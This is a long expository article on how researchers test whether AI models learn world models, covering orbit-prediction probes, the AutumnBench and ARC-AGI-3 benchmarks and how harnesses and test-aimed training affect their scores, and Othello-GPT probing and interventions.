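In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each of the two coordinates into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

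The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between planet and star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In this version of the probe, the labels were linear functions of the state instead of coin tosses. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

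In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions for five samples of systems. It found a different formula for each sample, including these:

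- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

None of the five equations resembles Newton's law. For comparison, the researchers gave the true state to an "oracle", a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples.

The oracle had a considerable advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. A light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same orbit around a star, so the positions barely reveal the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 in the simulations. The network had to infer the scale of the force from two labelled points per test system and store it in its weights for 1,000 systems. This may partly explain why the formulas were wrong, but not why the force predictions for our solar system were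 poor, because the researchers had scaled those forces so that mass did not matter. The formulas were also wrong when the researchers trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that they were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. These models date from 2025. A person who did not know what the numbers meant might also have missed the law.

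### A network that fits ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, searched the network's design for the cause of the failure, starting with the bins. At the start of training, each bin is represented by its own list of random numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original trained network, the best linear function for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way broke up into four clouds of points.

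In a simpler experiment with waves, they found that ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map of space. They argue that without such a map the network cannot calculate distances, let alone forces. This claim is somewhat too strong, since the original network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have represented them accurately in some form. But that form may well have made distances hard to compute.

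Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received coordinates as plain numbers. They also used simpler data, with one planet and a star whose pull was the same in every example. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this. With the best level of noise, the new networks predicted more accurately than networks with bins at every training set size.

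The remaining question was what these networks compute. The researchers trained linear functions to read two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity. The first was the force. The second was the shape of the orbit, described by the length and width of the ellipse and by a vector that points to where the planet comes closest to the star. The result depended on the *context*, the number of past positions available to the network:

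| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Two positions are enough to estimate the planet's velocity, which, together with its position and the force on it, determines how it moves next. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which makes long-range predictions more accurate because noise in any single position has little effect on the fit. Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian.

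They did not give either network the test that the original had failed. A linear function may be able to read the force from a network that does not use the force when it learns a new task. So the readings don't show that the Newtonian network would predict forces correctly after fine-tuning on a few examples, or that symbolic regression would find a single law in its predictions.

There is also a simple reason to expect good readings of the force's direction and components. On a short time scale,

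acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

For a circular orbit of radius 1 and the time step that Liu and colleagues used, this formula is accurate to about 0.3%. With the star's pull fixed, the force on a planet is proportional to its acceleration. If a network retains two positions and correctly predicts the next one, a linear function can therefore approximate the components of the force, however the network made that prediction. The formula doesn't explain the accurate readings of the force's strength, which is not a linear function of the positions.

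### Whether fine-tuning erases the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test itself. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge that the tester is looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of predicting the force in 50 settings outside the training range:

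| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear function of the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear function of the unchanged network's activity | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the network's activity, while the readings of mass stayed about the same. Internò and colleagues conclude that the original network had represented the physics and that the test overwrote that representation.

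They also point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which makes the data a poor basis for learning a general law. Fine-tuning on a wider range of stars might have damaged the network less. However, Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned their network on thousands of systems with varied stars and still got five nonsensical formulas. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the unchanged network contained a 1/r² term, but also a term that does not belong in Newton's law.

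The experiment shows that failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the information was missing. But Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network builds on its knowledge of the state when it learns something new. If a small amount of fine-tuning makes a network discard the planet's speed and distance, the network is not building on that knowledge, at least under that training procedure. A developer who plans to fine-tune the network needs to know this, but a scientist who wants to extract a law from it would learn more by studying the network before fine-tuning.

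Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. Linear readings of the explosion's energy had a correlation of only about 0.2, which rose to 0.71 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had presumably taught the networks to estimate the energy, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of what they had learned before.

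### Which world model the test looks for

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the second orbit study, Liu argues that a network can have a valid world model without representing forces. Most people can predict a ball's flight by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. In Liu's view, a transformer that continues ellipses has a Keplerian world model, and several world models may be equally good when the only task is to predict orbits.

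Liu and colleagues found ellipses in a network of their own, which used plain coordinates and added noise. They have not shown that the original network represented ellipses, and the poor readings from its bins suggest that it may have learned neither Kepler's account nor Newton's. The general point still stands, because Kepler's account describes the data very well. A hundred positions in a plane are 200 numbers. If the star's pull is known, four numbers determine them all: the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, and the planet's starting place on it. Newton's account also needs four numbers, two for the planet's initial position and two for its initial velocity. So for a single planet, a bias towards short descriptions would do little to favour Newton's account over Kepler's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly credits Kepler with a greater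 understanding of the orbits, because he could derive Tycho Brahe's tables of observations from a compact geometric model.

Vafa and colleagues generated their training data by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its elliptical orbit at any time without calculating a force. A perfect copy of the program that produced the data would therefore not contain the force they were looking for.

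One can also convert Kepler's four numbers into Newton's and back, so two histories that agree on one set agree on the other. The coin-toss version of the probe therefore could not distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one. The orbit version could, because its labels were linear functions of Newton's quantities. Position and velocity are complicated functions of the ellipse, so even a network with a perfect Keplerian model might need many examples to learn these labels. It could fail the test even though it represents the state correctly, because it uses different quantities.

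Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester must specify a world model in advance, and they call for methods that would discover the one a network uses. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa thinks that passing a test for a known law would justify more confidence in a network where the truth is unknown. But a network that fails may still have a world model different from the one the tester specified.

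To find out whether the difference matters, a tester needs situations where the two accounts make different predictions. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, illustrate this with two laws of attraction. Under one, the pull weakens with the square of the distance, as in gravity, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. In suitable units, an object that starts at distance 1 with sideways speed 1 follows the same circle under both laws, so no recording of that circle, however long or precise, can show which law produced it.

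If the object starts at rest at distance 2, the initial pull is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the object is at distance 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, a learner would pick the right law about 75% of the time from a single reading and about 98% of the time from an average of nine. Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for every pair of candidate laws, some permitted experiment can tell the two apart.

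A test can accept any account that makes the right predictions if the test includes enough different experiments. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses this standard for language models that explore a simulated world and propose its laws. The grading instructions count a proposal as correct if its predictions match those of the true law under all permitted interventions, even if it describes a different mechanism.

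For planetary motion, Liu suggests a wider range of tasks. Continuing an ellipse predicts the motion of one planet around one star, but not the motion of chaotic systems, such as three bodies of similar mass attracting one another. Newton's law applies to both cases. Liu and colleagues also speculate that only a network with a Newtonian model would work in situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this.

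A simple first test would be a collision that knocks the planet onto a new orbit. A network that uses only the last two positions could follow the new orbit after two steps, as long as similar orbits occurred in its training data. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, and its predictions might be wrong until the old points had dropped out of its context.

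## Testing in unfamiliar environments, and training aimed at the test

To use the inductive bias probe, a tester must specify a world model in advance. A tester who can't do this can instead let a system explore an unfamiliar environment, then give it tasks that are hard to solve without knowing the rules, whatever form that knowledge takes. Warrier and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol called WorldTest. They call its tasks *environment-level queries*, whose answers depend on the environment's rules as a whole rather than on one observed run. For example, asking a taxi driver how they would get to the station if the bridge closed is an environment-level query, while asking which way they drove yesterday is a question about one run.

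### Explore first, then answer

A test has six steps:

1. The tester tells the system what type of task to expect, e.g. planning, but gives no details such as the goal.
2. The system explores the environment without any reward. It can reset the environment to its initial state as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester draws the details of the task at random and derives a test environment from the original, for example by changing a rule or adding a goal.
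4. The system forms a policy for the test environment from what it has learned.
5. It acts in the test environment for a set number of steps.
6. The tester scores the result.

Exploration earns no reward, so a system cannot get through it by learning which actions score points. The tester looks only at behaviour, so people, language models and agents with an explicit world model can all take the same test.

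AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 problems in all. At each step, a player can press one of four arrow keys, click a cell or do nothing. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results by chance.

Warrier and colleagues describe one example world that is a treasure hunt on a 5 by 5 grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe. A blue bar along the top shows how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one cell, and clicking a hidden treasure turns it gold. Nobody explains any of this to the player. The three tasks could look like this in the treasure hunt.

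In *masked-frame prediction*, the player steps through a recording whose later pictures are partly masked, then chooses from six options what the mask hides at the end. A random guess is right one time in six. The recording might show the bar getting shorter as the probe moves down, followed by a click behind the mask. A player who understands the bar can work out where the treasure is and whether the click uncovered it.

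In *change detection*, one rule changes while the player is playing, and the player must report the step at which this happened. Suppose that the bar's random error grows from one cell to two. The change counts from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. A bar that is one cell too long could still be the old error, but a bar that is two cells too long could not. To notice the change, the player has to know how long the bar should be. A report that comes too early scores 0 and an exact one scores 1 (as does a report one step early). If the change happened at step t* and the player reports a later step t, the score is

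1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) × e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

This gives 0.71 for a report at twice the right step. However late the report, the score never falls below about 0.2.

In *planning*, the player sees how part of the grid should look, e.g. with the probe in the bottom right corner, and has to make it look that way without using resets. The score is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### The results and how to read them

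Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. The human score was 90.2%. Five language models from 2025 scored between 15.7% (Qwen3-235B) and 27.5% (o3). Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers added in 2026, reached 39.9%. The last row of the table is for a player who acts at random and understands nothing:

| Player | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
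|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Random play | about 16% | 16.7% | 39.9% |

The figure for planning comes from a random agent that Warrier and colleagues ran for up to 1,000 steps per attempt. In change detection, the same agent triggered the change 80% of the time. If it had then reported the last step of its game, it would have earned at least 0.2 points on each of those attempts, or about 16% on average across all attempts.

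All five models from 2025 therefore did worse at planning than random key presses. The comparison is unfair to them because they probably took far fewer than 1,000 steps, but it shows that a planning score without a penalty for extra steps depends partly on how long a player keeps trying. In change detection, even the best models scored only slightly higher than the random player. The clearest sign of understanding is in masked-frame prediction, where Opus 4.6 solved 19 of 43 problems, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

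The human score also overstates how well a typical participant did. Many online participants make little effort, so Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem. If five people solve a planning problem and 15 fail, the human score is 100%. The models had only one attempt per problem, to save money. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem would score about 30% under the models' rule and about 76% under the rule for people. The gap between 90.2% and 39.9% is therefore between a fairly good human performance and an average model performance. Scores can also depend on how the instructions are worded. On a subset of eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6% to 26% across four versions.

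Opus 4.6 scored above zero in two worlds where every earlier model had failed at all three tasks, but all the models still failed in 12 others. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

### Resets as experiments

People and models explored differently. Resets and doing nothing each made up about 12.5% of the different actions that people used, but together they made up less than 7% for every model from 2025. People reset all 43 worlds at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of them.

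After a reset, people tended to repeat what they had just done with a small variation, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one action. Warrier and colleagues measured how much the actions before and after a reset overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

In one of Claude 4 Sonnet's games, the world contained a single blue cell. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left and concluded that the controls were reversed. But the cell also moves by itself, as Claude saw later in the test recording. Waiting for a step would have revealed this, but Claude's notes from the exploration phase mention no attempt to do so.

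People also triggered more of the worlds' rules during exploration, 92.5% on average compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Within most of the models, triggering more rules correlated modestly with higher scores (0.3 to 0.4). Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that resets cause better learning. A researcher could test whether they do by forbidding people to reset or instructing models to reset.

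### Is this one more task score?

An AutumnBench result is still a task score. A player might detect a change by watching for anything abrupt, without knowing the rules. The result is also an average, so it falls well short of the worst-case condition in the theorem of Richens and colleagues on general agents. The tester announces the type of task before exploration, so a system can limit its exploration to what that type requires.

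A low score is also ambiguous, because a system can have a perfect model of the rules and still score badly by using it poorly. Warrier and colleagues tested a program with direct access to the true rules of every world, and people beat it on all three tasks. On the planning task, the program searched at most ten moves ahead.

The protocol still rules out more than an ordinary benchmark does. A system cannot have a finished policy for a world it has never seen, and it doesn't know the details of the task while it explores. Change detection is especially informative in principle, because it requires an expectation of what should have happened, which a policy need not contain. The three tasks also use the same rules in different ways, so one shortcut is unlikely to work for all of them. To take full advantage of this, a tester would let a system explore each world once and then set all three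 tasks without announcing them beforehand.

Warrier and colleagues also compared the ranking of six models on AutumnBench with their ranking on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.89 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.26 for a mathematics competition. They interpret the higher correlation as a sign that learning an environment's rules helps with programming. Six models are too few to establish this, and Chen and colleagues found that models have memorized part of SWE-bench Verified.

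### Practising for the test

Most AutumnBench worlds are programs of fewer than 50 lines. A developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model to explore them and solve the same three types of task. The model's score would rise even if the model had never seen a test problem. If its ability to learn other kinds of environment did not improve as much, this would be *curriculum overfit*, as with the driving school that drills its pupils on trips between hotels and stations.

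Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private, which prevents contamination but not curriculum overfit. Checks for copied test problems don't detect curriculum overfit either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find a paraphrased test problem, but it would miss a new task of the same kind.

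Practice on similar tasks is legitimate, and a test of learning requires some similarity. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tests whether agents improve with experience. *GDPevo* warns that an agent may improve just by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing useful to learn. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks.

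Comparisons between AI systems are unreliable when the systems have trained on different exercises. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a test for AI agents, based on animal experiments, in which developers choose their own training exercises. If two teams train different algorithms on different exercises, a difference in scores may come from the algorithms, the exercises or both. Psychologists who test animals have the same problem, so they take each animal's previous training into account.

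The closest established term is *training on the test task*, from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024). It covers any use of knowledge about the test during training, even if the training includes no test questions. They correct for this by giving all models the same practice on the task before comparing them. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 60%, but after the same extra practice they score 82% and 81%. Most of A's original lead then came from earlier practice. They argue that differences in earlier practice may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

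The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how either model would do on other tasks. Outsiders often can't make the correction, because it requires access to the models' weights or a developer willing to do the extra training.

### A benchmark designed against preparation

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' training undermined its earlier benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The official test puzzles were private but resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could exploit this resemblance. A model invents more puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover almost every kind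 of puzzle on the test.

The Foundation believes that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as plain numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though some of that material has been public since 2019. It doesn't show that Google generated puzzles for training or that the model's skill was limited to such puzzles. Preparation can help, however. A model with only 4 billion parameters won the 2025 competition, reaching 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with synthetic data and further training during the test.

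ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

The Foundation took several precautions against training aimed at the test. It published only 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. They considered the games too similar if this program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This check applies the idea of description length, because two games with a short joint solution share a lot of structure. Random play was also supposed to complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except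 on the easy first levels. This limit is much stricter than the one for AutumnBench's planning tasks.

The score rewards players who need few actions. For each completed level it is

(human actions / system's actions)²

so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. The baseline is the median of the people who completed the level on their first attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only 1/15 of the total. A system that completed just the first level of every game, with 3.7 times the human number of actions, would score about 0.5%. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two out of ten people completed each one.

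Counting actions penalises blind search but does not fully rule it out. The winner of a 2025 preview competition was a small network that predicted only which actions would change the picture and used these predictions to guide its search. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

According to the revised figures of April 2026, the best model at the release was Opus 4.6, with 0.50% on the semi-private set of 55 games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on that set, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

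| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories.

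ARC Prize concludes that Astra turns unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models and calls this a step change in the abilities of leading models. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions. But it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI says that Astra has reached the benchmark's ceiling, citing the 99.9% score. Its announcement also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra has improved both at solving unfamiliar environments and at learning them efficiently.

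### Help from the software

The choice of harness affects scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, and the adapter cannot explain this 54.9-point lead over Sol.

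Harnesses differ in the kind of help they give. In early tests for the Foundation, researchers built harnesses around a few public games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on BP35 at 0%. The Foundation concluded that the software contained strategies suited to some games and useless for others. ARC Prize's description of Astra's adapter does not suggest that it supplies strategies. The adapter manages memory, and it worked on nearly all of the private games.

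Whether memory management counts as outside help depends on what the test is for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, lists memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, so the adapter takes over part of the intended task. But a person who forgot everything except their written notes after each move would probably do worse too. Astra's score with the Standard harness may therefore understate how well it can model a game, while the 99.9% score reflects the model and its software together.

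A tester could separate the two by running several models in several harnesses. If Opus 4.6 also scored above 90% with an equally good memory system, the software would explain most of Astra's high score. If Opus 4.6 stayed near zero, the explanation would be Astra itself or how well Astra and its adapter work together.

### Better modelling or better preparation?

Astra's notes are direct evidence that it models the games. In one game, it recorded each control's operation and location. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze, combat and moving guards, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened. These programs are explicit world models, so a tester can run them and check their predictions for moves that Astra never made.

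However, the notes don't show how Astra became so good at this. OpenAI might have trained it on many generated games of the same general kind, and ARC Prize did not examine this possibility in its analysis. The Foundation calls this *domain-specific overfitting* and tries to discount its effect, but it can observe only how a model plays, not what the developer trained it on. The private games make such preparation harder, because a developer would have to anticipate mechanics that the public games don't show, but practice with thousands of grid games might still teach habits that are useful in almost any grid game.

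These explanations can both be true. Practice on generated games may have made Astra better at working out unfamiliar rules, just as practice in many cities might teach a driver to learn new ones quickly. It would be curriculum overfit only if the ability did not extend to games outside that family, and suspicion alone is no reason to assume so.

Tests in other kinds of environment would be the best evidence. AutumnBench would be a convenient start, because some of its worlds involve chance and its change detection task has no counterpart in ARC-AGI-3. But it also uses small coloured grids. A stricter test would drop the grid, for example by having the model investigate a simulated machine through written commands. If Astra learned such environments much better than earlier models did, it would be hard to attribute its success to practice with grid games. If its lead mostly disappeared, preparation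 would be the more likely explanation, provided the new tasks did not demand skills unrelated to learning rules.

The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows a game's rules and goal. The difference between this minimum and people's best first attempts is roughly the number of actions those people used to explore. Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. If it often came close to the minimum on its first attempt, it explored very little, which would suggest that it already knew similar mechanics. If it used some actions for informative experiments and then played efficiently, it more likely learned the rules during the game.

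OpenAI could settle much of this by stating how many similar games the training included and testing a version of the model trained without them. If that version scored nearly as well, training on similar games could not explain the original model's score.

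## What the inside of a model can show

A developer's account of the training data would help explain a high score, but it would not show what the training produced. Someone with access to a network's weights can look for a world model inside the network. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity, such as the position of a piece on a board.

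### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known probes involve the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change several squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

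To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%. The network had not simply stored whole games, but it might still have used shortcuts.

After each layer, the network's activity at a given move is a list of 512 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂. To train a probe for one square, a researcher runs the network on many games, records these lists and labels each with what is really on the square. A *linear* probe gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

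score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

Each answer has its own weights w. Training the probe adjusts these weights and leaves the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy is the share of squares it gets right in new games. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time, so accuracy means little without a comparison.

Li and colleagues compared linear probes with two-layer probes, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. They also probed a network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer:

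| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games. It did much worse on the untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves. The linear probe did poorly in every case, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

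Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had used the wrong labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these new labels reached 99.6% accuracy.

If ownership is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and turn is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add signals but can't multiply them, so when a network stores ownership and turn separately, a two-layer probe can recover the disc's colour but a linear probe can't.

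The result also fits the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which requires that a simple function can extract the state from the network's activity but not from its input. Who owns a disc meets the second condition because it depends on every capture so far, whereas a linear function of the list of moves can determine whether a square is occupied.

Even so, a probe with high accuracy per square can get at least one square wrong on many boards. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe on layer 5 of a public copy of the network. If errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right in only 68% of positions (0.994⁶⁴). The errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make that share higher.

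### Did the probe learn the task?

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language network, with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

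| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real labels. But the large two-layer probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise. If so, accuracy on the control task depends partly on the network, which is a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that this accuracy comes from the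 probe alone, because a method that seemed highly selective by other measures still scored 74% on random labels.

Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than the shuffled ones.

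The untrained network served a similar purpose for Othello. Nanda's use of linear probes gives further reassurance that the probe isn't working out the board itself, because a weighted sum is too simple to compute a long series of captures.

### Does the network use what the probe reads?

A selective probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which a creature overhears an Othello game and calls out legal moves. Someone then finds seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board, which suggests that the creature keeps track of the game. To test whether it relies on the seeds, one could change a "black" seed to a "white" one and listen to the next call.

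Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its prediction. If the new board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted legal moves left out plus illegal moves included. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity:

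| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable boards (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, unreachable boards (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding a direction (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every legal move missing from the list is replaced by an illegal one, so an imperfect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the list was perfect for at least 94% of the edited boards. The results on unreachable boards are the most impressive, because no legal game could have produced those boards. The network cannot have learned what to play on such a board as a whole, so it must be combining information about separate squares. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which applies the approach to poker, reports that later work on chess also found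 boards that could be read from inside a model, and that editing them changed the predicted moves.

A successful edit is much better evidence than an accurate probe that a network uses a representation, but a failed edit is hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues edited one layer, the next layer sometimes restored the original disc, so they had to edit several layers in a row. A researcher who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network did not use its representation of the board.

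The edits also tested only the model's prediction of the next move. *Emergent World Beliefs* describes a world model as an internal state that evolves roughly as the environment does, and an edit that lasts for one prediction doesn't test whether the state evolves that way.

The network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does, either. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the network first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

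### A bag of heuristics

Probes and edits do not show how the network computes the state of the board. In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers examined its neurons and argued that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that are often right and that fix one another's errors. Kumar and colleagues quote one of these rules: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

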